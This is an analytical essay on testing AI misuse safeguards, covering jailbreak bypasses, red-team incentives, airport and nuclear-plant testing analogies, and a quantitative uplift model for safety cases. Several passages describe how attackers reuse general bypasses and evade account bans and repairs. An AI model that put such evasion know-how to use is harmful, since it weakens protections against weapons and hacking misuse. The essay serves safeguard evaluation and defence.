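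Anthropic regards publicly available general bypasses as the most important threat to its safeguards against weapons misuse. It pays outside companies to watch public forums and black markets for these bypasses. It also believes someone without specialist training would probably need dozens of answers over weeks or months.

However, reusing a bypass is not always easy. In the public challenge, participants who had already answered seven questions still needed at least three hours for the eighth. On the sixth question, they needed at least 40 rounds of feedback from the grader. If the adversary with 20 spare hours also needed three hours per question, 30 answers would take 90 hours, even with the shared bypass. A less skilled person without a grader might need even longer.

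A bypass can also make a model's answers worse. When Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of difficult science questions, it scored 74.2 percent normally, but 32.3 and 49 percent under two kinds of bypass. But UK AISI says its general bypasses produce answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. The loss of accuracy therefore depends on the bypass, and a developer can't assume that every future bypass will cause one.

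A safeguard test should measure both the effort of finding a bypass and the effort of using it, as smartcard evaluators do. After a red-teamer finds a bypass, the developer could give it to someone less skilled, along with new questions, and time how long that person takes to get useful answers. A new Anthropic scale for rating bypasses of hacking safeguards comes close to separating the two kinds of effort. According to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards*, the scale accounts for how easily people could discover a bypass and, separately, how easily they could turn it into a weapon.

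### Monitoring, bans and repair

A developer could object that the example with 50,000 hours assumes nobody responds to attacks on a released model. Developers can watch for attacks, close accounts and repair weaknesses, so an hour of attacking may achieve less after release than it did in the test. Anthropic makes this point about its public challenge, during which it deliberately left the classifiers unchanged.

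The challenge partly supports the argument. Its 339 main participants averaged nearly 900 chats each, which would be easy to notice. If a developer closed every account after 100 suspicious chats, someone making 900 would need nine accounts. In the closed bounty, Anthropic counted people as active only if the classifiers had blocked them at least three times, so all 183 had done something a monitoring system could notice. But a careful adversary could spread the work over many accounts, or practise on a similar model first.

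OpenAI argues that bans and refusals add up over a long task, because useful help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges, and an attacker who needs a separate bypass for each one faces exponentially rising effort. The working time would rise only in proportion to the number of exchanges, but the chance of avoiding every block does fall exponentially. If each exchange has a 95 percent chance of getting through, the chance that 50 in a row get through is about 8 percent. With a general bypass that works 99.9 percent of the time, that chance is 95 percent. The length of a task therefore offers good protection against narrow bypasses but much less against general ones.

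Repair limits how long a bypass remains useful. Anthropic said in 2025 that it could often adjust its classifiers within one to 10 days, although a fundamental weakness might take weeks or months. Suppose 25 different general bypasses appear at random times during a year, and each repair fixes only one of them:

| Time from discovery to repair | Share of the year with at least one working bypass |
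|---|---|
| 1 day | 7% |
| 10 days | 50% |
| 40 days | 94% |

Fast repair makes a large difference, but an adversary can use a bypass before the developer hears about it, and one who keeps it private may have it for much longer than 10 days. To help it investigate such cases, Anthropic began keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, which it says harmed its relations with them. It also started a programme to review possible hacking bypasses that outside researchers send in.

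The evidence that these measures work is still limited. Developers describe their monitoring in some detail, but they can't count the adversaries they fail to notice. Anthropic detected the suspected Chinese state group only after it had attacked about 30 organisations. OpenAI says it reproduces reported bypasses, addresses them and tests again. But a configuration problem prevented UK AISI from verifying OpenAI's repair for GPT-5.5. After the repairs to GPT-5.6, the institute still expected further testing to find similar bypasses.

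None of this helps with an open-weight model, because the developer can't monitor or repair the copies that people have already downloaded.

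## What testers gain by finding or missing a fault

A surveyor who gets most of their work through one estate agent has a reason not to look too hard for damp. The agent earns a commission only if the house sells, and may recommend another surveyor next time. Even if the surveyor is skilled and spends all day in the house, the buyer can't be sure that a clean report means the house has no damp.

Test pilots and red-teamers can be in the surveyor's position, because the company that wants a pass often pays them.

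### Motives of pilots, adversaries and red-teamers

A test pilot is on board, so a fault that makes the aircraft uncontrollable may kill the pilot long before it kills a passenger. This gives even a manufacturer's own pilot a strong personal reason to find such faults. The incentive is weaker for faults that endanger only less skilled pilots. If an aircraft needs constant small corrections, a test pilot may make them easily, leaving line pilots to bear the risk. Boeing's pilots assessed MCAS in a simulator, where nobody is at risk.

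A pilot who finds a fault may also have no control over what happens next. Boeing, for example, has no record of telling the FAA that one of its test pilots had been dangerously slow to respond to MCAS.

An adversary gains only by succeeding. The ransomware seller whom Anthropic caught, for example, could not have made money from refused requests. An adversary can also break the law, for instance by opening accounts with stolen payment cards, while a red-teamer is not allowed to. A developer can partly make up for this by giving its testers new accounts as they need them.

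A red-teamer who finds nothing may still get paid, and one who finds a serious fault may delay a release the client is eager to make. Tests of airports and nuclear sites provide better evidence than AI red-teaming does about how much these incentives matter.

### Undercover tests at American airports

In 2015, undercover testers tried to carry mock explosives and banned weapons past Transportation Security Administration (TSA) screeners at American airports. Officials briefed on the results told ABC News that the screeners had failed 67 of 70 tests, or about 96 percent (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015, *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports*).

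The testers worked for John Roth, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, who investigates the department, including TSA, but doesn't run it. Roth told a House committee (*TSA*, 2015) that the tests covered eight airports of different sizes and that the results were consistent at all of them. He called the results "disappointing and troubling". He couldn't confirm the figure of 67 in public because TSA classifies its test results as secret.

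An organisation that fails a test can protect its reputation by describing the testers as exceptional. In 2013, TSA's head told Congress that its own red-teamers were "super terrorists" who knew its procedures and could conceal things that even the best terrorists could not. After the 2015 tests, officials again implied that the testers had special training, according to The Washington Times (2015). Roth replied that they were ordinary auditors, which matters because more skilled attackers could presumably do at least as well. The auditors may still have had one advantage, because they did not risk prison and had less reason to look nervous.

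The 67 failures don't show whether independence made the testers more successful, because nobody else ran the same tests. *Aviation Security* (Grover, 2016), testimony from Congress's audit agency, describes a later, more useful comparison. In a separate TSA programme, local staff used role players to test the screeners. TSA hired a contractor to repeat this testing at 40 airports, and the screeners did worse against the contractor than against the local testers.

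TSA suspected that the local tests had been leaked. It was already concerned because some airports detected far more than others in the same tests. Local managers oversaw the tests and were responsible for the screeners' training, so a leak would have made their airport look better. But TSA was still investigating the cause, and a screener may just have recognised a role player. Partial results from the next six months suggested that the gap had narrowed after TSA told the managers what the contractor had found. Checking some of the tests may therefore have led people to run the rest more honestly, or at least more carefully.

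TSA's in-house testers also found faults. Roth told another House subcommittee that the agency's own covert tests had shown failures similar to those his tests found, according to Defense Daily's *TSA's Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says*. This can be true even if the local tests were too easy, because TSA also had a separate red team that looked for weaknesses in the whole system.

The greatest difference came after the tests. Roth said his office had reported some of TSA's problems for years, but the agency had not acknowledged that it needed to correct them. Within 24 hours of receiving the preliminary results in 2015, the head of the department ordered a plan of action. He also moved TSA's acting head to another job after the press reported the failures. An independent tester who can report to Congress may therefore achieve more than an in-house tester who finds the same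 fault.

### Mock attackers at nuclear plants

Before 2001, the mock attackers who tested an American nuclear plant could include the plant's own guards. Trial exercises later showed that these teams did not always attack as well as a credible enemy would, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC's Oversight of the Force-on-Force Program* (2006). In December 2003, the NRC decided that the industry should set up a single, better-trained force. In June 2004, the industry's trade association gave the contract to Wackenhut, a security company that already guarded about half of the country's nuclear plants.

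POGO, a watchdog group, told the NRC that this was a "blatant conflict of interest". Wackenhut had a reason to attack its own guards gently. An NRC director also wondered whether it might attack harder at plants guarded by its competitors, which could help it win those plants' contracts. A tester with a stake in the result can make a product look better or worse than it is.

In response, the trade association promised that the manager of the mock attackers would report directly to Wackenhut's chief executive, that the attackers would come from all nuclear sites, and that nobody would attack the plant where they normally worked. About a third of the attackers came from other companies. The inspector general considered these steps reasonable but found that they could not guarantee that the attackers and the guards would be completely separate. The steps were also voluntary, so the NRC had no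 power to enforce them. In March 2006, the manager who was supposed to keep the two groups apart moved to an operations job in the same company.

The NRC kept control of other important parts of the test. Its inspectors chose the targets, approved the plans of attack and decided the result, and its contractors followed the attackers throughout. The inspector general's staff watched three exercises and saw nothing irregular. This is weak evidence that every exercise was honest, because even if one in five had been visibly irregular, the staff would have had a 51 percent chance of seeing none of those in three exercises (0.8³). However, the inquiry reported no case in which Wackenhut's attackers had deliberately lost.

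The industry originally opposed a single attacking force because it might in time become stronger than the design basis threat that plants must withstand. This is a fair objection if the test is meant to show that a plant meets the rule. But the same argument helps a plant operator who wants weaker opponents, so the regulator needs to decide how skilled the attackers should be.

The evidence of cheating was stronger at Y-12, a nuclear weapons site in Tennessee where a Wackenhut subsidiary provided the guards. In June 2003, computer simulations predicted that the guards would decisively lose two of four mock attacks, but they won all four. The site manager became suspicious and asked for an investigation. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004) found that two of the participating guards had seen simulations of all four attacks the day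 before. Both denied that this affected their actions, but the inspector general called the results "tainted".

Several current and former guards also described leaks and disabled equipment in tests going back to the mid-1980s. The investigators considered their accounts credible but found no documents to support them. Two employees named by witnesses denied leaking information.

The guards' employer had an incentive to do well because its award fee depended on an evaluation of its performance. It received $2.2 million in award fees and an "outstanding" rating for the period that included the June test, according to The Vindicator's *Probe finds guards cheated in nuke plant terrorism drills*. The company also helped plan the tests, so it had access to information that its guards were not supposed to see.

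The manager noticed the problem because he had a prediction to compare with the result. An AI developer could similarly record how many bypasses it expects a red team to find, then investigate if the team finds far fewer. It should also keep the people who built the safeguards from learning which attacks the testers are planning.

### Flat fees and further contracts

The simplest way to pay a red-teamer is a flat fee. Because the tester earns the same amount whether or not they find a bypass, they can spend a week on a difficult idea that may fail. But they can also spend the week on easy ideas they know will fail, and the developer may not be able to tell the difference.

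The prospect of another contract can matter more to testers than the fee for the current one. Suppose a red-teaming company earns a fixed fee of $100,000 per contract, and expects an 80 percent chance of another contract if it reports no serious fault but a 60 percent chance if it reports one. Reporting a fault then costs the company $20,000 on average. If the developer's security staff choose the testers and want to hear about faults, the percentages could be reversed. It therefore helps to know whether the person who hires the red team is also responsible for releasing the model on time.

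### Whether payment per finding buys persistence

Payment per finding removes the reason to keep quiet. However, a tester who looks for a difficult bypass may earn nothing for months of work. Suppose skilled testers can earn $75 an hour elsewhere, and are equally likely to find a general bypass in any hour. The longest average search for which a prize pays as well as other work is the prize divided by 75:

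| Prize for a general bypass | Longest average search worth starting |
|---|---|
| $15,000 | 200 hours |
| $25,000 | About 333 hours |
| $150,000 | 2,000 hours |

The first two prizes are the most a tester could earn in two of Anthropic's programmes. Testers who cared only about money would not start looking for either prize if finding a bypass took 2,000 hours on average, or if it took 20,000. So we can't tell from an unclaimed prize whether a safeguard takes 2,000 hours to bypass or 20,000.

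Luck makes the work even less attractive. If finding a fault takes 200 hours on average, a tester has about a 14 percent chance of finding nothing in 400 hours, or ten weeks of full-time work. Someone with rent to pay may not want to risk going that long without pay.

A developer that also rewards smaller findings may get mostly those. If a narrow bypass takes 5 hours to find and pays $500, the tester earns $100 an hour. A general bypass that takes 200 hours and pays $15,000 earns the tester only $75 an hour. The developer would have to pay more than $20,000 for the general bypass to make it the better-paid choice.

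Anthropic avoided this problem in its closed bounty by asking for a general bypass. But participants averaged only about 16 hours each, so the programme seems to have produced many short attempts more than sustained effort. Money was evidently not the only motive, since people attacked the public version for two days before Anthropic announced any cash prizes. Some people enjoy the puzzle or want a reputation for solving it.

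A developer that wants testers to persist could pay them by the hour for an agreed period and add a large prize for a general bypass. Testers would then be paid even if they found nothing, and the prize would give them a reason to try the ideas most likely to work. This costs more than a prize alone because the developer also pays for unsuccessful work. An adversary's backers may also pay regardless of results, since a state can pay its hackers a salary for years.

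### Shares in the company

In-house testers may own shares in the developer, so they can lose money when a release is delayed. Suppose a tester has $1 million in shares, and reporting a fault would delay a release and reduce their value by 2 percent, or $20,000. If the tester says nothing, misuse of the model might cause a scandal that halves the value of the shares. Staying quiet is then financially better unless the tester thinks the chance of a scandal is above 4 percent, because 4 percent of $500,000 is $20,000.

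This calculation leaves out the harm to everyone else. A 1 percent chance of a disaster that killed thousands of people would be far too high, but it would reduce the expected value of the shares by only $5,000. Most testers presumably care about more than their shares, and many would report the fault anyway. Still, a developer could reduce this conflict of interest by giving its red team a larger salary instead of shares.

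Shares can also encourage honesty if a scandal is likely and testers must keep them for several years. A tester who can sell the week after release has less reason to worry about what happens later.

### Who may publish the results

A tester who has signed a confidentiality agreement may find a fault and want to report it, but the developer decides who else hears about it.

Honest tests can mislead readers when a developer chooses which reports to publish. Suppose a model has a serious fault, and five independent teams each have a 40 percent chance of finding it. The chance that all five miss it is about 8 percent (0.6⁵), so five clean reports would be fairly good evidence that a model has no such fault. But the chance that at least one team misses it is about 99 percent, so a developer that could choose which report to publish would almost always have a clean one. Readers therefore need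 to know how many teams tested the model and what each found.

It is reasonable to keep some details secret, since a published bypass helps people who could never have found it. Roth agreed that TSA was right to classify the specific weaknesses his auditors had found. But a confidentiality agreement can protect the method while letting testers publish how long they worked, what access they had and whether they succeeded. Roth's auditors could also give their full results to Congress, so TSA was not alone in knowing them. An AI tester who is allowed to report only to the developer has no equivalent of Congress to report to.

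### Legal risks for outside researchers

Researchers who test a released model without a contract can usually publish what they like, but their testing may break the developer's rules. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues found in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that leading companies' terms of service prohibited independent research into most sensitive flaws. Researchers feared lawsuits, and companies had suspended some researchers' accounts without warning or a chance to appeal.

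These penalties may deter honest people more than adversaries. Someone using a false name can open another account after a ban, but a researcher may need the account for all their other work. Longpre and colleagues say some researchers may therefore study harmless problems instead of dangerous ones, delay reporting what they find, or share it only with close contacts. The evidence comes from informal discussions among the researchers and their colleagues, who would benefit from more protection, so it can't show how common these effects are.

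The paper proposes two kinds of "safe harbour", meaning protection for people who follow agreed rules:

- **Legal protection.** The company promises not to take legal action against researchers who work in good faith and follow its policy for disclosing weaknesses.
- **Technical protection.** The company doesn't suspend researchers' accounts for their tests. It could let trusted universities or nonprofits approve researchers in advance, or offer a clear way to appeal against a suspension.

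One objection is that adversaries would claim to be researchers. Requiring university approval would stop most of them but also exclude capable people with no university connection. An appeals process would be open to more people, although a researcher could lose weeks of work waiting for a decision.

A company's promise can't protect researchers from others, such as prosecutors. The US Department of Justice has said that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, but it defines such research in terms of security flaws. Longpre and colleagues want to protect research on any behaviour that a company's policy forbids, so the department's policy may not cover all of it.

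Disclosure rules also affect what a tester gains. Under coordinated disclosure, the tester tells the developer first and publishes after an agreed time. The tester gets credit for the discovery, and the deadline gives the developer a reason to fix the fault. A 90-day deadline would give Anthropic plenty of time for its usual classifier adjustments, but perhaps not enough to fix a fundamental weakness. Waiting achieves less with an open-weight model, which the developer can't fix after release.

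A safe harbour makes testing less risky but doesn't pay for it. Many companies' access programmes offer some support, but Longpre and colleagues argue that the programmes are underfunded and may favour researchers who share the company's values or know its staff. A researcher who hopes to join one has much the same reason to be tactful as a contractor who wants more work.

### The case for in-house testers

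Developers have good reasons to do much of the testing themselves. Their staff can start before a model is finished, switch individual safeguards on and off, and retrain the model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120b. If a request fails, an outside researcher often can't tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked it. An in-house tester can check which happened, and can report a bypass to the engineers and test the repair on the same day.

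In-house testing can also improve safeguards in the longer term. The NRC's staff preferred an industry force partly because its members would return to their own plants after two or three years and teach the guards what they had learned. A red-teamer who later helps design classifiers would be useful for the same reason.

A developer also has reasons to find faults, since misuse may drive away customers or lead to lawsuits. These reasons are strongest while the developer can still repair the fault quietly. They are weaker when the repair would delay a release or make the model refuse too many harmless requests, and they give the developer little reason to tell the public about it. In-house testers are therefore a good choice for finding and repairing faults, but not for deciding alone whether the model should pass.

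### Outside evaluators and auditors

An evaluator who works in the developer's offices but for another organisation could have much of an insider's access without owning shares in the company. However, working there doesn't change who pays the evaluator or what they may publish. If the developer chooses the evaluator, pays for the work and can end the arrangement, the evaluator still has a reason to avoid causing trouble. Longpre and colleagues point out that letting a company select its own auditor creates well-known conflicts of interest.

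A law that requires an outside audit makes it harder for a developer to avoid testing, but the developer may still be free to choose a lenient auditor. A regulator could prevent this by charging every developer a fee and assigning the auditors itself. Developers would still pay for the audits, but none could reward an auditor for a clean report by hiring them again.

Government testers such as UK AISI don't depend on a developer for their salaries, but they may depend on its cooperation to test a model before release. A developer that disliked their findings could give them less time or access for the next model, unless the law guaranteed both. Individual evaluators may also want to please the developer because they hope to work there one day. Banning them from taking such a job for a year or two after they leave government would reduce that incentive, but it would also make evaluators harder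 to recruit.

The nuclear case suggests that a promise of independence is more reliable if somebody can enforce it. The NRC could not enforce Wackenhut's promises, but it could choose the targets and decide the result itself. An AI regulator could choose some of the harmful requests that testers must try to get the model to answer, and receive the results at the same time as the developer.

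## From a red team's result to a claim about adversaries

Even a skilled, persistent and well-paid red team finds out only what its own members can do. If they need half a day to get each harmful answer, the developer still has to decide whether that is slow enough to stop other people.

UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* divides this decision into two parts. The developer needs a measure of how well its safeguards work and a value of that measure that is good enough for a given level of risk. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, describe one way to find both. Their measure is the time an attacker must spend getting past safeguards to have a given number of harmful requests answered. A hypothetical developer measures this time with a red team, then estimates how much harm misusers would still do if they had to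 spend as long.

### The claim and the adversary

The developer tries to show that its AI assistant, with safeguards in place, doesn't raise the expected harm from one kind of misuse above a fixed threshold. The threshold is a number, such as deaths or dollars of damage per year, because nobody can compare the measured effort of evading the safeguards with a word like "high".

The adversary is a novice, whom Clymer and colleagues define as someone with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000 to spend. They define a misuse attempt as a novice spending more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm in one specified way.

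This definition leaves out criminal groups, states and trained biologists who work alone. The developer addresses them with a separate claim that the assistant could push the risk over the threshold only by helping novices in the specified way. The evidence for that claim comes from experts' assessment of capability tests, not from the red team. If the capability tests understate what the model can do for a professional, the safety case fails even if the red team has done everything right.

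A developer would now find this claim hard to defend for hacking, because a suspected state group has already used Claude for attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) puts Astra at the company's Critical level for hacking. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Professionals would presumably value that help as much as novices would.

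### Comparing the red team with a novice

The argument needs a premise about the testers. Clymer and colleagues require red-teamers to be "more competent on average than individual novice misuse actors", and to have competitive resources and good incentives. The developer supports each part with evidence:

| Part of the premise | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Competence | The developer hires contractors for their technical record of getting past safeguards |
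| Resources | Red-teamers have at least the resources and information a novice would have, including access to black markets where people sell bypasses |
| Incentives | The developer pays large sums for success, and red-teamers own no shares in the company |

The developer also must not train its safeguards on the red team's requests, except through the same repairs it makes in ordinary use. Otherwise the safeguards might stop the methods the red team used but remain weak against other people's.

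The contractors earn a flat wage plus a bonus that grows with the risk they demonstrate, while participants in a public bounty earn money only when they succeed. The developer drops contractors who do much worse than the others, to keep the rest motivated. But a contractor who is afraid of losing the job may stick to familiar methods rather than pursue a difficult idea that could take two months and fail.

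*Safety Cases* (2024), an earlier paper that Clymer co-wrote, required only that a red team be "sufficiently competitive" with malicious users. It pointed out that to argue this, a developer must first identify those users, their resources and their motivation. Defining the novice provides this information for one group of people.

However, the words "on average" make the premise weaker than the argument needs. On the earlier scale of skill, contractors at 70 are more competent on average than novices who average 20, even if one of those novices is at 85. Such a novice could exist because the definition limits a novice's money and knowledge of the dangerous field but not their skill with AI models, and they could help all the others by sharing a bypass. The developer should meet the higher standard that Clymer and colleagues set in their advice on recruitment, which is that contractors' skill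 at getting past safeguards should be an upper bound on novices' skill.

### Measuring the evasion cost

The test begins with a set of harmful requests that experts think a novice would need to make. If the real requests are too dangerous to show to a red team, the experts can substitute safer ones, but the developer must show that it trained the safeguards to refuse the substitutes as thoroughly as the real requests. The people who build the safeguards don't see the requests.

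Each red-teamer then tries to get as many requests answered as possible. The developer scores every answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as a model without safeguards would give. Plotting requests answered against time spent produces one evasion-cost curve for each red-teamer.

Suppose one tester needs a new narrow bypass for every request, at half a day each. Another spends 20 days looking for a general bypass and then needs almost no time to use it:

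| Requests answered | Tester with narrow bypasses | Tester with a general bypass |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 days | 20 days |
| 50 | 25 days | 20 days |
| 100 | 50 days | 20 days |

A novice who needs 10 answers would do better with the first method, but one who needs 100 would do better with the second. A single figure, such as the time to the first bypass, would not show this difference.

The developer measures the effect of account bans separately. If it kept banning its red-teamers, they would spend much of the test opening new accounts instead of looking for bypasses. So it lets them continue, tells them when it would have banned them, and adds the time needed to replace each account to their totals. A second red team measures that time, and experts adjust it for illegal methods that testers can't use. If a tester got 10 answers in five days but would have lost two accounts, and each takes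 two days to replace, the developer records a total of nine days.

The timing of repairs needs a similar correction. The hypothetical developer updates its model and classifiers every 24 hours to block new bypasses. A novice can use only a few answers a day, so a repair may arrive before the novice has gained much from the bypass. A red-teamer with 100 requests waiting could get them all answered in an afternoon. During the test, the developer therefore makes repairs every 24 hours or whenever a tester has received as many answers as a novice could use in a day, whichever comes first. Daily repair is optimistic, since Anthropic often needed one to 10 days.

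Finally, the developer combines the curves and extends them to cover more requests than the testers completed. If the best tester stopped at 40 answers and a novice needs 100, the curve beyond 40 is a guess. Clymer and colleagues therefore prefer to keep the red team working for as long as the model is in use.

### From evasion cost to expected harm

If each answer took a year of evasion, nobody would need mathematics to see that the safeguards worked. For less obvious cases, Clymer and colleagues propose an "uplift model", which calculates the extra harm to expect each year because the assistant exists. It uses these quantities:

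- *a* is the number of misuse attempts in a year, and *D* is the average damage from a successful one.
- *f*(*t*) describes how novices differ in the time *t* they are willing to spend on an attempt.
- p_none(*t*) is a novice's chance of success after time *t* if there is no assistant.
- p_pre(*t*) is the chance with an assistant that has no safeguards, and p_post(*t*) is the chance with one that has them.
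- *Q* is the number of harmful requests a novice would make each day without safeguards.
- *E*(*r*) is the evasion cost of *r* requests, which comes from the red team.

The central equation links the last two success curves:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Without safeguards, a novice takes *r*/*Q* days to make *r* requests. With safeguards, the novice needs those days plus the time spent evading the safeguards, and then has the same chance of success. At 5 requests a day, 100 requests take 20 days. If evasion takes another half day per request, that adds 50 days, for a total of 70. So if an unprotected assistant gives a novice a 2 percent chance of success after 20 days, the protected one gives the same chance after 70 days.

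Whether 50 extra days prevent much harm depends on how long people persist. If every novice gave up after 30 days, nobody would get as far as 100 requests. If they were all willing to spend a year, the safeguards would delay that point but wouldn't prevent it. For each situation, the model therefore averages the chance of success over everyone's willingness to spend time, then multiplies by the number of attempts and the damage:

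expected harm = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The extra harm is the result with p_post minus the result with p_none.

Suppose 100 novices a year make an attempt, and they spend 50 days on it on average. Each day adds 0.02 percentage points to their chance of success without an assistant, or 0.1 points with an unprotected one. With half a day of evasion per request, the work that used to take one day takes 3.5 days. Each day then adds only about 0.029 points:

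| Situation | Average chance of success | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 1% | 1 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 5% | 5 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 1.4% | 1.4 |

The protected assistant adds about 0.4 successes a year, compared with 4 for the unprotected one. The developer multiplies 0.4 by the average damage and checks whether the result is below the threshold.

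### Checking the equations

The paper's equation 2 should give the expected harm without an assistant, but it uses p_pre, the success curve for an unprotected assistant. By the paper's definitions, it should use p_none. This is almost certainly a misprint, because the surrounding text describes the case without AI correctly and p_none would otherwise not appear in any equation.

In the example, anyone who copied the formula with this error would get 5 expected successes a year without an assistant instead of 1. The protected assistant, with 1.4 expected successes, would then appear to prevent 3.6 a year. Since safeguards can only slow a novice down, the printed formula could never show that a protected assistant adds any harm, so every model would pass.

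The central equation also needs a lower limit. If evasion took a full day per request, one day's work would take six days, and the expected successes would fall to about 0.83 a year, fewer than with no assistant. But a novice could stop using an assistant that slow and have the original 1 percent chance. The developer should therefore use the higher of p_post and p_none.

Even that may be too low, because in the model novices make the same requests in the same order however long evasion takes. A sensible novice would spend half a day getting an answer that saves a week, and look up the rest elsewhere. Clymer and colleagues accept that some of their assumptions are false but say a developer can make all of them conservative, so that they overstate the risk. Here the developer would have to allow for novices who choose their requests well.

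Averaging the evasion time too early can also make the danger look smaller than it is. Suppose 90 of the 100 novices need half a day per request, while the other 10 share a general bypass and need no time. The calculation then gives about 1.8 successes a year, or 0.8 more than without an assistant. A developer that first averaged everyone's evasion time, to 0.45 days per request, would calculate only about 0.5 more. The developer can avoid this mistake if it treats *E*(*r*) as varying between people, as the paper defines it, and knows how many of them have the bypass.

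Most of the other numbers come from experts' judgment, which may be poor. The forecasters in Hong's trial overestimated how well novices with AI would do, but experts could as easily underestimate them on a different task. Like an uplift ratio, the model leaves out the possibility that AI will encourage more people to try.

Clymer and colleagues call the uplift model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". They argue that an uncertain model is usually better than none, and a written model lets critics dispute a particular number. But making every number conservative could burden developers with false alarms. The model is most useful when its result is far from the threshold, because plausible changes to the inputs would not change the decision.

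### After release

A red team's pre-release result can become outdated when new people start attacking the model. The hypothetical developer therefore keeps testing, and promises to improve the safeguards or restrict access within a month if its estimates show the risk approaching the threshold.

Clymer and colleagues checked whether a month is fast enough by simulating a general bypass that suddenly made the safeguards useless. With their example numbers, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, because novices still needed time to carry out their plans.

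This leaves two months to spare only if the developer notices the bypass at once. If people used it privately for ten weeks before the developer found out, a one-month response would come too late. The method also depends on harm requiring many requests over days or weeks. If a single answer let someone cause a disaster the same afternoon, the developer would have no time to respond. The paper leaves such cases as an open problem.

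### Advantages for a weaker red team

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind call it naive to argue that outsiders will fail to cause harm if the developer's own testers failed, since a bad actor may put in much more effort. To compensate, they recommend giving the red team extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or looser safeguards.

A classifier might normally block any conversation it rates as at least 50 percent likely to be harmful. If the developer raises that threshold to 80 percent during the test, more requests get through. If the red team still fails, that is better evidence that the stricter released version would stop adversaries. Shah and colleagues also want to separate the red team from the people who build the safeguards, so that the two groups don't share blind spots.

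The red team in the misuse safety case can choose which requests to attempt and in what order, which gives it an advantage over a real novice, who needs particular answers at particular stages. Suppose 60 of 100 requests take two hours each and the other 40 take 20 hours each. A tester who starts with the easy ones gets 60 answers in 120 hours. A novice who meets easy and hard requests in that proportion would need about 552 hours for 60 answers. But both need 920 hours for all 100, so the advantage disappears if the misuse requires every answer.

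Testers also learn the score of each answer they submit, and may submit one every five minutes, whereas a novice with a wrong answer might discover the mistake only after days of failed work. Clymer and colleagues say the developer could instead penalise wrong submissions, which is more realistic, or tell testers the correct answers in advance, which makes their task easier still. Penalties work only if the testers don't already know the answers, but people who have tested several models may know them.

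Red-teamers need at least as much information about the safeguards as a novice would have. This condition is weaker than requiring full knowledge, so a developer could meet it by giving its testers the description it plans to publish.

Letting testers keep their accounts makes the test easier to run. It leaves the final estimate of the effort evasion takes about the same, because the developer adds back the time each ban would have taken.

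The safety case also uses a model without refusal training, which answers every request. This model provides the standard for scoring answers and the curve p_pre, which show how useful the assistant would be if the safeguards failed completely. The red team doesn't attack this model, but a developer could let its red team attack such a model with only the classifiers in place, which would be an extreme way of loosening the safeguards. OpenAI did the opposite in its jailbreak tests of GPT-6 Astra, keeping the refusal training and removing the classifiers and other safeguards it uses in the released product. Each arrangement measures only some of the layers.

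### Whether the advantages reach stronger adversaries

All of these advantages make the red team more likely to do at least as well as a novice. Representing people more capable than the red team is harder, and depends on what those people have that the testers lack.

Giving a red team extra information can make up for some of the extra time an adversary has. Suppose an adversary spends 400 hours working out how the classifiers behave and another 100 hours using that knowledge to find a bypass. A red team that reads a full description of the classifiers on the first day can skip most of the 400 hours.

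A developer could measure this time saving on an older model. If one group needed 300 hours on average to find a general bypass without the description, and a similar group needed 100 hours with it, each informed hour would equal about three uninformed ones. A 1,000-hour test by informed testers would then equal roughly 3,000 uninformed hours. In the earlier example, skilled people spent 50,000 hours attacking a model in its first year, so even with this generous adjustment, the test would cover only 6 percent of their work.

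Skill is harder to replace, because a description of the safeguards won't give testers an idea that only a better attacker would have. Loosening the safeguards helps, but as with switching off a whole layer, nobody can say how much skill it makes up for.

A developer could check part of this by giving a weaker red team its planned advantages and having it attack a model that stronger experts have already broken. One candidate is the version of GPT-5.6 for which UK AISI's experts reportedly found general bypasses that FAR.AI's combination of published techniques did not. If the weaker team now finds bypasses as quickly as the experts did, the advantages have raised it to roughly their level for that model. But the test can't show how the team compares with attackers more skilled than the strongest team willing to take part, and a state may employ such people.

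To adapt the safety case to state groups, the developer would need a new evasion-cost curve, which only a red team as capable as a state's hackers could supply. Experts could try to estimate the other differences. State groups would make fewer attempts, persist for longer, do more damage and have a better chance of success without AI.

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that although red teaming can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, researchers don't yet know how to relate that difficulty to overall risk. The uplift model partly solves this problem for novices. For stronger adversaries, the developer has to rely on capability tests or restrict who can use the AI model, because the red team's failure gives too little evidence of what they could do.

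### How developers word a pass

UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers begin by stating what their safeguards must achieve, and considers it valuable to name the threat actors and the assumptions. A reader can then see whom a pass covers. The wording of results in 2026 varies in how much of this it includes:

| Claim | Tester | Effort | Access | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
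| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra is "significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol" | Internal and external testers, and automated attackers | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Anthropic: catastrophic risks from Claude Opus 4.8 "remain low given our current mitigations" | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Cunningham and colleagues: no red-teamer found a general bypass that consistently gave highly detailed answers to every question | Human red-teamers | Over 1,700 hours | Not stated | Not stated |

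The first two claims come from system cards, and the third from a research paper on Anthropic's classifiers. A document may give more detail elsewhere, but people are likely to quote the summary.

OpenAI's claim compares Astra with an older model, and Astra could be much harder to misuse than that model but still be easy to misuse. Astra's refusal rate in OpenAI's cyberattack tests was 91.5 percent. If each attempt independently had an 8.5 percent chance of getting past Astra's refusals, someone who made 10 attempts would have about a 59 percent chance of at least one success. Attempts in practice aren't independent, and classifiers would block some of them, but the refusal rate alone isn't enough to estimate how long an adversary would need.

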